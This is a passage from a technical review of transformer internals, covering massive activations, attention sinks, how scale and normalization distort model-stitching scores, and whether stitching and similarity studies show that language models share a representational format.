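The second, third and fourth rows show that sinks can form without very large activations. In the last row, activations are ten times the usual size, but few sinks form. The gate lets a head switch off directly, which makes sinks and very large activations largely unnecessary. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these designs, though it might not reveal worse performance on particular tasks.

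Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, changed the residual stream itself. Their models keep several streams $s_i$ and update each by mixing instead of adding:

$$s_i' = (1 - \beta_i)\,s_i + \beta_i\,f(h)$$

A learned gate sets $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1, and $h$ is a weighted average of the streams. A value that one layer writes no longer persists automatically. With $\beta_i = 0.1$, only 12% remains after 20 updates. In the standard model, massive activations appeared after the seventh layer, whereas the version whose gates compete with each other had no significant ones. Neither did Full Attention Residuals, an earlier design in which each layer takes a weighted average of all previous outputs. The largest standard model, with 770 million parameters, had a validation loss of 2.621 nats, while the best gated version had 2.586.

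Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, reaches the opposite conclusion with a design called Ledger Residuals. It tests the idea that massive activations arise because one stream has to serve as both working space and answer. The design therefore splits the stream into a working stream $D$, which layers can write to and erase from, and an answer stream $C$, which layers can only add to:

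$$C_l = C_{l-1} + c_l\,P(D_l)$$

Here $c_l$ is a learned gate and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the output head reads only $C$. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters, one run per design, and reports that massive activations re-emerged in the answer stream at both sizes. These are the figures for the larger size:

| Stream | Largest coordinate relative to the median one | Its size at the first token relative to the average token |
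|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger, answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger, answer stream, stronger pressure to write rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Ledger, working stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |

By the definitions above, this isn't clear evidence of massive activations. The middle column averages each coordinate over all tokens, so in a text of 1,000 tokens, a single value 1,000 times the normal size would only double the average. In the standard model, the largest coordinate is about as large at the first token as elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension. In the answer stream, the two figures together imply a value at the first token roughly 24 times the typical size, far below the usual threshold of 1,000 times.

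The answer stream's large coordinate may also come from the working stream. The answer stream accumulates mapped copies of the working stream, the map $P$ starts as the identity, and coordinate 22 is the largest in both streams. The working stream still uses ordinary attention, so the design removes none of the reasons for a sink. The results of Zheng and colleagues therefore don't contradict Vemula's, since only the design of Zheng and colleagues stops the stream from carrying large values forward at full strength.

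Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that large activations protect a network against small changes to its input. In their theory, a very large value keeps the hidden state away from the boundaries where units in many networks switch on or off. Across Pythia training checkpoints, large activations and robustness to small, deliberately harmful changes in the token embeddings increased together.

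In another test, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare kept 59% of its predictions under attack, but only 2% once its four largest activations were set to zero. Setting four random activations to zero left 57%. But removing the largest activations also cut accuracy without any attack from 63% to 26%, so the model may have become fragile because it was badly damaged. Setting the largest activations to their mean would be a better test if they are nearly constant. The proof also leaves out attention and normalization.

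In these GPT and Pythia models, the large values occur at every token, so most of this evidence concerns outlier dimensions. Fahradyan and colleagues also found large activations in image networks without attention, and attention sinks can't explain those.

According to Vemula's summary, *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) offers another interpretation, that massive activations regulate gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight. Setting activations to zero in a finished model can't test this, because no training takes place. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, since several of their models trained to about the same perplexity with much smaller activations. If massive activations regulate gradients in standard models, the models with smaller activations must regulate them in some other way.

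## How large coordinates and normalization distort a stitch

Cosine similarity and $R^2$, the usual scores for a stitch, both depend on squared values. A few very large coordinates can therefore produce a good score for a map that gets all the others wrong. Because of normalization, an error in one large coordinate also changes the size of every other coordinate that the next layer receives.

### One coordinate of 1,000

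If one coordinate of a hidden state is 1,000 and the other 4,095 have a typical size of 1, the squared length is $1{,}000^2 + 4{,}095 = 1{,}004{,}095$, and the large coordinate accounts for 99.6% of it. Two states that share this large coordinate have a cosine of about 0.996 even if their other coordinates are unrelated.

Now suppose the coordinate is this large at only one token in 512, as with a massive activation. It still contributes 1 million to the total squared size of those 512 tokens, which is roughly 3.1 million, so it accounts for about a third. A map that predicted this coordinate correctly and predicted the average for all the other coordinates would have an $R^2$ of 0.32, although it had learned only to recognize one kind of token.

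The distortion can be larger in real models. If Llama2-7B's ordinary coordinates follow a bell curve, then with the values given earlier, the same useless map would have an $R^2$ of about 0.98 on texts of 512 tokens.

An outlier dimension inflates cosine similarity. If a coordinate is close to 1,000 at every token, all cosines are near 1, but $R^2$ hardly changes, because it measures variation around the average and this coordinate barely varies. A massive activation at one token in 512 instead inflates $R^2$ but hardly affects the average cosine, since the other 511 tokens don't have it.

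The maps Sadeghi and Becker fitted between three models give some reason to distrust $R^2$ in practice. The table shows how well the maps fitted neutral text and how much of the effect of truthfulness steering vectors remained after mapping. Each cell covers the two maps into that model.

| Target | $R^2$ on neutral text | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.69 and 0.70 | 53% and 44% |
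| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 and 0.56 | 69% and 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 and 0.50 | 62% and 54% |

The maps into Gemma had the highest $R^2$ but transferred these vectors worst. $R^2$ didn't predict how well sentiment vectors transferred either, since they kept most of their effect in Qwen. Six maps between three models are too few to establish a rule, but a high $R^2$ into Gemma may only mean that Gemma's highest-variance directions are easy to predict.

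Cosines between steering vectors can be just as misleading. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma kept 72% and 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own vector, even though their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than those of vectors computed from shuffled labels. When Sadeghi and Becker gave less weight to directions with high variance within each class, the cosines rose to as much as 0.50 and 0.64. Gemma's own vector apparently lies mostly along high-variance directions that have little to do with sentiment.

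### How normalization spreads an error

In the example above, RMSNorm divides the state by 15.7, so the large coordinate becomes 63.9 and the typical ones 0.064. The next table shows how the typical coordinates change if the map's only error is in the large one.

| Token | Correct value | Mapped value | Other coordinates after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 900 | 11% larger |
| First | 1,000 | 0 | 15.7 times as large |
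| Ordinary | 1 | 30 | 9% smaller |
| Ordinary | 1 | 100 | 46% smaller |

If the large coordinate is 900 instead of 1,000, it hardly changes after normalization (63.8 instead of 63.9), so nearly all of the error ends up in the other coordinates. At an ordinary token, a value of 100 is only a tenth of a massive activation, but it nearly halves the size of every other coordinate in the next layer's input.

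Such errors are likely when two models have massive activations at different tokens, as Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B do. In the example from the previous section, the largest value in Llama2-7B was 2,622 at one token and 802 at another. Suppose these were the first token and a period, and a least-squares map had to predict Llama2-13B's massive activation from this coordinate alone. The map would write 91% of the correct value at the first token. At the period, where the correct value is close to zero, it would write 28% of the first token's correct value. Adding the second massive coordinate of Llama2-7B wouldn't help, because the ratio between the two coordinates is almost the same at both tokens. The map would have to distinguish the tokens by their ordinary coordinates.

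### When a large coordinate changes the map

A large coordinate in the target always affects the score, but it doesn't necessarily affect the rest of the map. If $p_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix $P$, and $y_i$ holds the values of target coordinate $i$ over all tokens, the squared error is a sum of separate terms:

$$\lVert PX - Y \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \lVert p_i X - y_i \rVert^2$$

Each row appears in only one term, so plain least squares finds the same weights for coordinate 17 whether coordinate 18 has a typical size of 1 or 1,000. Ridge regression does too if the penalty $\lambda$ is fixed.

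The separation between coordinates breaks down in several common situations. If the experimenter chooses $\lambda$ by the total error on held-out text, the largest coordinates mostly determine the choice. If gradient descent stops early, it may have fitted the large coordinates but not the small ones. A low-rank map has to use its few dimensions where the squared error is largest. A rotation can't fit each coordinate separately because its rows must stay at right angles.

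Chen and colleagues' inversion penalty also links the rows, and it makes the relative size of the two models' states matter. Each term of their loss is in the units of the state it reconstructs. If B's states were ten times as large as A's, the same relative error would count a hundred times as much in B as in A. Training would then favour a down map that preserves whatever the up map needs to recover B's states, even if its outputs resembled A's real states less. As suggested earlier, a down map of this kind may be one reason the round trips from B to A and back did so much better than the one-way stitches. Dividing each model's states by their typical length before training would remove the imbalance.

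Large coordinates in the source cause a different problem, because every row of the stitching matrix uses them. If one source coordinate is 1,000 at the first token, an error of 0.01 in a weight that multiplies it adds 10 to a target coordinate at that token, which is ten times the target coordinate's typical size.

### Scale differences between models

The overall scale of a model's states is arbitrary and varies enormously between models. Slightly before the middle of each model, Sadeghi and Becker found typical state lengths of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. The average variance of a coordinate within a class of texts, such as positive reviews, was about 0.01 in Llama (a standard deviation of 0.1) and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma (a standard deviation of 63 to 84).

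These figures imply that the models differ in more than scale. Multiplying the variance by the number of coordinates (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,840 in Gemma 3 12B) gives the squared length of the part that varies from text to text. This part accounts for around 40% of the total squared length in Llama but only 1 to 2% in Gemma. Nearly all of a Gemma state is therefore the same for every text in the class, and the states of two unrelated texts would have a cosine of about 0.98 or more.

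This probably explains why Sadeghi and Becker had to steer Gemma more weakly than Llama and Qwen. They set the strength of steering relative to the length of the state. A 10% push worked for Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma it disturbed the predictions on neutral text about a hundred times as much, so they used 1% there. By the calculation above, a 10% push in Gemma is about as long as the entire varying part of the state. A 1% push is about 8 to 10% as long as that part, similar to the 16% for a 10% push in Llama. The spread of the states is thus a better unit than their length for comparing interventions across models.

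An affine map fitted by least squares corrects for a difference in scale automatically, since it can multiply everything by the same factor. Methods that combine several models have to correct for it explicitly. In SharedSAE, the common dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained for four small models, the models vote on which features to use, and their typical state lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. The team tried three ways of counting the votes in an early version:

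| Votes | Qwen's share | Llama's share | OLMo's share | Gemma's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| After scaling each model's states to a standard size | 24% | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| After dividing each vote by its own length | 25% | 23% | 25% | 25% |

With raw votes, Gemma's votes determined almost all the features. Scaling the states overcorrected and left Gemma with the smallest share. If the small Gemma's states also consist mostly of a constant, scaling them by overall size would shrink the varying part too much, which would explain the small share.

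The imbalance did little harm. The dictionary kept 91.9% of the separate SAEs' explained variance with raw votes and 93.0% with normalized ones. Scale mattered far more when one model's activations went through another model's decoder. Without the per-token rescaling described earlier, the explained variance fell from 60% to about −4,200%, meaning the squared error was about 43 times the variance.

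### How the stream grows with depth

The stream also changes size within a model. If a layer's output is at right angles to the stream, the stream grows by a factor of 1/c, where c is the cosine between the states before and after the layer. Liu and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.99 in OPT-175B, which would mean growth of 1% per layer, or a factor of 2.6 over its 96 layers. The smaller OPT models had cosines above 0.95, so their streams would grow by at most about 5% per layer.

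These estimates come from angles, not measured lengths. In Llama 3.1 70B, layer outputs tend to point against the residual stream in the first half of the network and along it in the second half, so most of the growth in length should come late. Massive activations can also change an average over tokens considerably. With the values for Llama2-7B, one token with massive activations among 512 would raise the root-mean-square length of the states about sevenfold. That average would jump after the second layer and drop near the end, even if the states of ordinary tokens grew smoothly. Using the median length avoids this problem.

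Even a push of the same relative size doesn't have the same effect at every depth. Sadeghi and Becker added a truthfulness vector 10% as long as the state at different layers of Llama. It changed the predictions on neutral text by 0.0004 nats at layer 4 and by 0.0062 nats at layer 28. This is a fifteenfold difference in KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small push, so the late push was about four times as effective for its size. (The vector itself also differed from layer to layer.)

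### Remedies and what they discard

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it loses or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the first token | Massive activations there no longer inflate the fit | The map gets no training for that token |
| Centring | Constants no longer inflate cosines | The target's average, which one has to add back |
| One scale factor per model | Models have comparable sizes | Coordinates within a model remain unequal |
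| Standardizing or whitening | All coordinates or directions count equally | The difference between strong and weak directions |
| Ridge penalty | Weak source directions get smaller weights | Any content in those directions |
| Fitting normalized states | All tokens count about equally | The length of each state |
| Training on downstream loss | Errors count by their effect on the output | Resemblance to the target's own states |

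**Dropping the first token** from the fitting data can cause problems when the stitched model runs. The map was fitted only to ordinary values of the source's massive coordinate, so it has to extrapolate to a value a thousand times larger. Giving the target its own average state at the first token could avoid this. Replacing the massive activations of Llama2 models with their average did no harm, so this might do little harm, although it would lose any information about the first word in the rest of that state.

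Leaving out special tokens, as Chen and colleagues did, removes the massive activations at the first token only if the text begins with a special token. It doesn't remove those at periods or ordinary words. A filter based on size would be more thorough. Ognev and colleagues checked for tokens whose activations were more than eight times the median size and found none at about 85% of the depth of their four models. Halfway through Qwen3-1.7B, 0.015% of tokens exceeded this limit. Their alignment also skips special tokens, which may have removed many of the cases.

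**Centring**, or subtracting the mean from each coordinate, affects cosines, rotations and maps without a constant, such as those of Yom Din and colleagues, but not a least-squares fit that includes a constant. It barely reduces massive activations, because a value of 1,000 at one token in 512 adds only about 2 to the mean.

Standardizing divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, while whitening does the same for each principal direction, so that all directions have equal variance. Neither changes the predictions of plain least squares, since the map can undo any invertible change of coordinates. They do change the results of ridge regression and rotation fits, as well as the score. Whitening is risky because it enlarges directions that contain only noise as readily as ones the target uses. Standardizing doesn't remove massive activations. In the example, the large coordinate has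 a standard deviation of 44, so its value at the first token becomes about 23, while its ordinary values shrink to about 0.02.

The effect of **a ridge penalty** depends on the scale of the source model's states. The penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the weight of each direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ is a sum over tokens that grows with the size of the states. With 10,000 tokens and $\lambda = 100$, a direction with a variance of 0.01, typical of Llama, keeps half its weight, while one with a variance of 5,000, typical of Gemma, keeps almost all of it. Sadeghi and Becker chose the penalty separately for each map on held-out text. Gorbett and Jana used $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ for their stitches between final hidden states. If they applied it to sums over tokens, as in this formula, it would only have stabilized the calculation.

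**Fitting normalized states** works best when nothing after the stitch depends on a state's length. Gorbett and Jana got the same MMLU scores whether they fitted maps before or after the final normalization, which is followed only by the output head. Earlier in the model, length matters because later layers add to the stitched state. If a layer normally adds a vector of length 6 to a state of length 64, the same vector will be much longer than a state of length 1 and will dominate the sum. Zhang and Xin's mapped states had this problem because they were far too short.

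Restoring a typical length only partly solves the problem. Ognev and colleagues tested SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary whose training rescales every state to length one. SPARC explained 73% of the variance in the four models' states when they restored each state's true length, but 64% when they used each model's median length instead.

Normalized states also make it harder to transfer an SAE. If the SAE expects states after LayerNorm, its features become

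$$f = \sigma\big(W_e\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(P_\downarrow h_B + c_\downarrow) + b_e\big)$$

LayerNorm divides by a number that changes from token to token, so a fixed matrix can't absorb it the way it could absorb purely affine steps. One can still run the steps in sequence, but the result isn't an ordinary SAE for the larger model. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their own GPT-2 SAEs on unnormalized states instead of using the published ones, which work on normalized states.

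**Training on downstream loss** avoids having to choose how to weight the coordinates, but, as described earlier, it takes more computation and may produce mapped states that look nothing like the target's own.

There is little direct evidence on which remedy works best for a stitch. Chen and colleagues varied only one part of the loss, the strength of the inversion penalty. Sadeghi and Becker compared ridge maps on raw states with rotations fitted to centred states, so both the kind of map and the preprocessing differed, and they tested the rotations only on probes. When Ognev and colleagues linked a new model to their dictionary through another model's stream, a ridge map did better than a rotation fitted to states of length one, but these two methods also differ in more than one respect.

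Their cleanest test used SAEs for single models, where switching from scaled to raw states changed the explained variance by at most 0.002. This suggests that a single scale factor matters little when only one model is involved. The test doesn't cover massive activations, because those states had none. To compare the remedies for stitches, one could fit a stitch between the same two models, such as GPT-2 Small and Medium, with each remedy in turn and compare the next-token losses, scoring the first token separately.

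## Whether these results show a shared representational format

There are two arguments for a shared format based on these experiments, one about the layers of a single model and the other about separately trained models.

### The argument from skipping and moving layers

The argument within one model has two premises:

1. A frozen model keeps working when some of its middle layers are missing or run in another order.
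2. A layer can do its job only on a hidden state whose format it can read.

The conclusion is that the middle layers read and write one format.

The first premise holds for many models, within limits. The second is nearly true by definition, but it helps only if the moved layers still perform their usual functions on unfamiliar states. Each layer changes the residual stream only a little, so a moved layer receives mostly the same input as it would in its original position.

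The conclusion also combines the claims that layers share coordinates, that what one layer writes stays readable along the same direction in later layers, and that different layers write the same content along the same direction.

Shared coordinates come with the architecture. Let $w_y$ be the output head's row for token $y$, $x_0$ the embedding and $f_l$ what layer $l$ writes. Ignoring the final normalization, the token's score is

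$$w_y^\top x_0 + \sum_l w_y^\top f_l$$

A layer can therefore raise this score directly only by writing along $w_y$. This holds even with random weights. But a feature such as "this text is a contract" has no row of its own in the output head, and the formula allows two layers to write it along different directions.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to derive more from the architecture. Their theorem covers any feature that a later component, such as the output head, recovers from the hidden state through a linear map. If the component computes $w^\top h$ and the result depends only on the feature, then the hidden states of two texts with the same feature can differ only at right angles to $w$. What the component reads about the feature therefore lies along $w$ in every text, so "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would need the same direction.

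The theorem applies to one given readout, so it supports a common format across texts rather than across layers. It allows a readout at layer 10 and another at layer 20 to use different directions. It also doesn't cover features that only a nonlinear step can extract.

To test the theorem, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the output head. The model got about 95% of the answers right, but a linear probe on the same states got only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded. So a model with a nonlinear output can arrange its states in a way that a linear probe can't decode, though it doesn't always do so. It is less surprising that a linear probe works on a model with an ordinary output head, because that head is itself a linear classifier. If the head gets the answers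 right, a linear probe on the same states can too.

In a more informative experiment, they compared each Llama 3 8B attention head's output for a name, such as "France", with its average output for texts that only imply the name. In 86 to 98% of the heads, depending on the task, the output for the name was closer to the average for texts that imply it than to the average for texts that imply something else. Named and implied content therefore tend to share directions at the same depth. To test this across layers, one could take the direction for "France" from one layer and look for the implied France at another.

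Within one model, probes and lenses give better evidence of a format that persists across layers than layer-skipping does. The Sudoku probes worked unchanged from layer 4 to layer 7, and a tuned-lens translator works almost as well at neighbouring layers as at its own. The logit lens fails on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that early states stay readable. Few experiments have tested whether different layers write the same content along the same direction.

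### The argument from affine maps

The argument between models also has two premises:

1. After an affine map, the target's later layers can use the source's hidden states to predict text.
2. An affine map is too simple to compute content that the source lacks.

The conclusion is that the two models arrange the same content in the same way, up to an affine map.

The first premise holds only to a degree. One-way stitches within a family multiplied perplexity by 1.2 to 2.5, so the later layers could use much, but not all, of what they received. The second premise is right about new nonlinear features, but a fitted map can still exploit correlations, such as how often "Francisco" follows "San".

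These results imply that the two models share some content in linearly related form. Success with a rotation is better evidence that the format is the same than success with an unrestricted affine map.

At the last layer, a linear relationship can exist for a reason that has nothing to do with how the models compute.

### Linear identifiability

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that equal predictions force the final states of two models into a linear relationship. Their model family includes language models of the usual kind:

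$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the final hidden state after normalization, and $g(y)$ is the output head's row for token $y$. A second model has $f'$ and $g'$, and both have width $M$. The theorem has two conditions:

- The models give every token the same probability after every text.
- There are $M$ pairs of tokens $(a_i, b_i)$ for which the differences $g(a_i) - g(b_i)$ are linearly independent, and the same is true of $g'$. Roeder and colleagues call this diversity.

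Then there is one invertible matrix $A$ such that $f'(x) = A f(x)$ for every text.

The proof is short. The log-odds of two tokens are linear in the final state, because the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\ln \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x)$$

Equal predictions mean equal log-odds. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the matrices whose columns are the $M$ differences in each model. Then

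$$L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x)$$

Suppose two models of width one have the tokens "yes" and "no", and the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows is 2 in the first model and 5 in the second. If the models give equal log-odds, their final states $f$ and $f'$ satisfy $5f' = 2f$, so $f' = 0.4f$. In general, a final state of width $M$ is a list of $M$ log-odds written in different coordinates. The diversity condition is easy to satisfy because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width in the hundreds or low thousands.

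Roeder and colleagues also used SVCCA to compare the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layer correlated much more strongly between models than the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theorem. It also explains why Gorbett and Jana could exchange output heads between model families, though that exchange doesn't show that the models reason alike.

Real models don't meet the first condition. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, for example, have different losses, so they can't be making the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions doesn't guarantee a nearly linear relationship between their representations.

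KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but the final state also encodes their log-odds. Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, but the log-odds of the second token against the third change from 2.9 to −2.9. Nielsen and colleagues can therefore bring the KL divergence as close to zero as they like by making the models ever more confident, without bringing the states any closer to a linear relationship. They also trained image classifiers that performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar states. In synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar states.

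They then define a distance based on log-probabilities and prove that models that are close by this measure have nearly linearly related final states. A low stitching penalty doesn't show that two models are close in this sense, because the penalty is also an average dominated by likely tokens.

### Why the theorem doesn't reach the middle layers

The proof works because log-odds are linear in the final state, but this isn't true of a middle state because nonlinear layers follow it. Suppose model A stores a number $z$ halfway through, while model B stores $z^3$ and its later layers take the cube root. The two models can make the same predictions, yet no affine map turns $z$ into $z^3$ for all values.

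*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers only the last states before the softmax for this reason. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise concludes that the guarantees in an influential line of theory apply only to the last layer, so the case for linear features in middle layers is empirical. It also describes an example where the result depended on how researchers defined the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were 62 to 75% accurate at detecting whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at detecting whether it belonged to the player about to move. So a failed linear test may only show that the experimenter chose the wrong feature.

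A newer theorem does reach the middle layers, under an extra condition. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, consider two training runs of the same model that both reach the lowest possible loss and whose outputs the data fully determine. Suppose the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances between states by at most a factor of $1 + L$. Then a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift, brings the middle states of one run to within

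$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2}$$

of the other's, where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. If the later layers preserve all distances, $L$ is zero and the match is exact. The bound loosens quickly, since the square root is already 0.14 for $L = 0.01$ and 0.46 for $L = 0.1$.

Nelson and colleagues point out that many common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but say the condition is difficult to test. It may well fail in language models, because a middle state can hold information that matters for later tokens but hardly affects the next one. The layers that compute the next-token probabilities then have to shrink differences in that information to almost nothing. The theorem also compares two runs of the same design, so it doesn't cover models of different sizes.

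### Deriving similarity from the data

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, start from the data instead of the architecture. (The title refers to Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they scale.) They generate artificial languages from trees. A root symbol turns into two symbols, each of which turns into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols below. A sentence and its translation have the same upper tree, much as real translations express one meaning in different words.

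For such data, an exact method called belief propagation gives the best possible next-token prediction. It works up from the observed tokens to probabilities for the hidden symbols, then down to the next token. Doshi and colleagues assume that successive layers store these steps in order. Under this assumption, the first and last layers hold mostly language-specific symbols and the middle layers also hold the shared ones, so translations should look most similar in the middle layers.

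Eight-layer transformers trained on these languages had this profile, both when one model learned two languages and when two models learned one each. The profile was stronger when the languages shared more levels. OLMo-3-7B showed a similar profile on English and Polish. The theory also predicts that subtracting the part of each state that is linearly predictable from the previous layer makes translations more similar, and Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in pretrained models.

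Roeder and colleagues found the highest similarity at the end, which seems to conflict with this result, but the GPT-2 models all processed the same text, whereas a sentence and its translation have different next tokens. Two models that process the same language share the whole tree, so the theory gives no reason for similarity to fall at either end.

Doshi and colleagues measure similarity by whether the same sentences are neighbours, so two models can score as similar without a linear map between them. They also assume, rather than derive, that each layer stores its beliefs linearly. Their theory therefore explains which content two models share at each depth better than it explains why an affine map would connect them.

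They distinguish similarity from alignment, in which the same directions carry the same content, so a readout trained on one language also works on the other. In their models, alignment developed only when enough training sentences mixed the two languages. This matters for the argument within one model because it means a single stream can hold equivalent content in two different sets of directions, so shared coordinates don't ensure a shared format.

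### What similarity measures find

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT-like ones to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence at the second-to-last layer and computed the distance between every pair of sentences. They measured the agreement between two models as the rank correlation between their lists of distances. This method, called representational similarity analysis (RSA), needs no map between the streams.

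Agreement was highest for natural sentences. When both models read the same altered input, it was:

| Input | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Sentences with one noun, verb or adjective replaced by an invented word | about 0.48 |
| Lists of real words | 0.38 |
| Grammatical sentences with invented content words | 0.34 |
| Lists of invented words | 0.31 |

Two models' representations thus agree to a fair extent even on strings with neither grammar nor meaning. Both models still receive the same letters, and similar strings probably produce similar states in any model. Correlations aren't additive, so subtracting 0.31 from the score for natural sentences doesn't measure shared meaning. But a score of 0.3 is clearly not evidence of shared meaning.

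In another test, only one of the two models received altered sentences. Paraphrasing lowered agreement from 0.47 to 0.44, and scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Swapping roles, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed agreement, although it changes who did what. Changes to negation, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" with "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18.

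The agreement was also coarse. On web text it was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when Wu and Khosla restricted the comparison to the closest neighbours (0.5% of the sentences). The models consistently represent a recipe as unlike a court ruling, but are much less consistent about which of two recipes is closer to a third. A stitch needs the finer distinctions too, since they can determine the next token.

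*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to four transformers and Mamba, a state-space model. Mamba has no attention and compresses the text so far into a memory of fixed size. Mean agreement at the final layer was 0.64 on 160 short texts and 0.65 on a second set. Pairs of models had the same nearest neighbour for a text 32% and 41% of the time, where chance is 0.6%. Pairs that included Mamba scored lowest but still far above chance, so two models can agree to some extent even when one has no attention. The study is small, and the researchers wrote the test texts themselves.

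"Stitching across Layers and between Language Models through the Residual Stream" also reports attempts to match texts between models. At the final layer, rotating each model's 100 strongest directions into a common space identified the right text among 32 candidates in 91 to 93% of cases, compared with 82 to 85% for pairwise linear maps. In the middle layers, accuracy was only 26 to 40% with the rotations and 56 to 67% with the linear maps. Agreement between the models' distances was also lower there, at 0.33 to 0.45.

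Massive activations may partly explain the poor results in the middle layers. In those layers, two directions held 98 to 99.8% of the variance in the four transformers, but 10 to 20% in Mamba. Gabriel and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens, including the first. If the first token has a value of 1,000, it adds 100 to the average over 10 tokens and 50 to the average over 20. The averaged states would then differ mostly because the texts differ in length. Leaving out the first token would show whether the middle layers really are so different.

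### Models that share no vocabulary

The models in these studies were all given the same strings, and many had overlapping training data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) removed both similarities by comparing models that were each trained on a single language. Its main models, from the Goldfish family, have 125 million parameters, separate vocabularies and separate training texts. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training data.

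Across 36 pairs of languages, the CKA similarity between the models' final states for translated sentences averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were paired at random. For five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained by different groups, the averages were 0.71 and 0.18. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to meaning. But translations also tend to match in length, names, numbers and punctuation, and random pairing destroys these matches too.

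They then fitted maps on about 4,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages and tested how often the mapped state was closest to the correct translation:

| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 |
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |

The rotation had a larger error but found more translations. For English and French, it worked best in the middle layers, with 98% at layer 8, whereas Gabriel and colleagues got their worst results in those layers. Zhou and colleagues had far more training sentences and gave later tokens more weight when averaging. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the first token makes up 0.5% of their average, compared with 5% of a plain average, so a massive activation on that token would distort their average less.

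A third experiment tested whether a model for another language could use the English model's states after rotation. The model read a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" in its own language. At every layer from a chosen depth on, Zhou and colleagues replaced its state at the country's name with the English model's rotated state for a different country, such as France. They counted the replacement as a success if the probability of "Paris" rose, which happened in 66 to 85% of cases across five target languages. The success rate was 76 to 98% with the target model's own state for France, about 50% with random vectors that had the source's statistics, and less than 50% with the English state without rotation.

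The measure is lenient, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as a success. Any replacement that suggests another country could also count, since removing Germany lowers the probability of "Berlin" and leaves more for other capitals. Inserting the rotated state for Spain and checking how often the probability of "Paris" rises would show how specific the effect is. The depth for each language was also chosen partly by how well the rotation worked.

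Even so, this is some of the best evidence for a format shared between models. Bello and colleagues assume a shared tokenizer and shared training data in their hypothesis, but these models had neither. Linear identifiability can't explain the result either, because the models predict different tokens. The models still have in common the content of the texts and whatever structure the languages share.

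### Rival explanations and controls

A stitch can succeed for reasons other than a shared format. The table lists the main ones, with a control for each:

| Rival explanation | Control | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted map does the work | Stitch from an untrained model | Bansal and colleagues, on vision networks |
| Token identity is enough | Stitch from the source's token embeddings | Gabriel and colleagues compared embedding layers, without a stitch |
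| Any typical state would do | Use mapped states from a different text | Zhang and Xin; Cárdenas Piepereit |
| The models share a tokenizer and training text | Use models that share neither | Zhou and colleagues |
| Equal predictions force a linear map | Cut well before the output and run the target's remaining layers | Chen and colleagues; Tedeschini |

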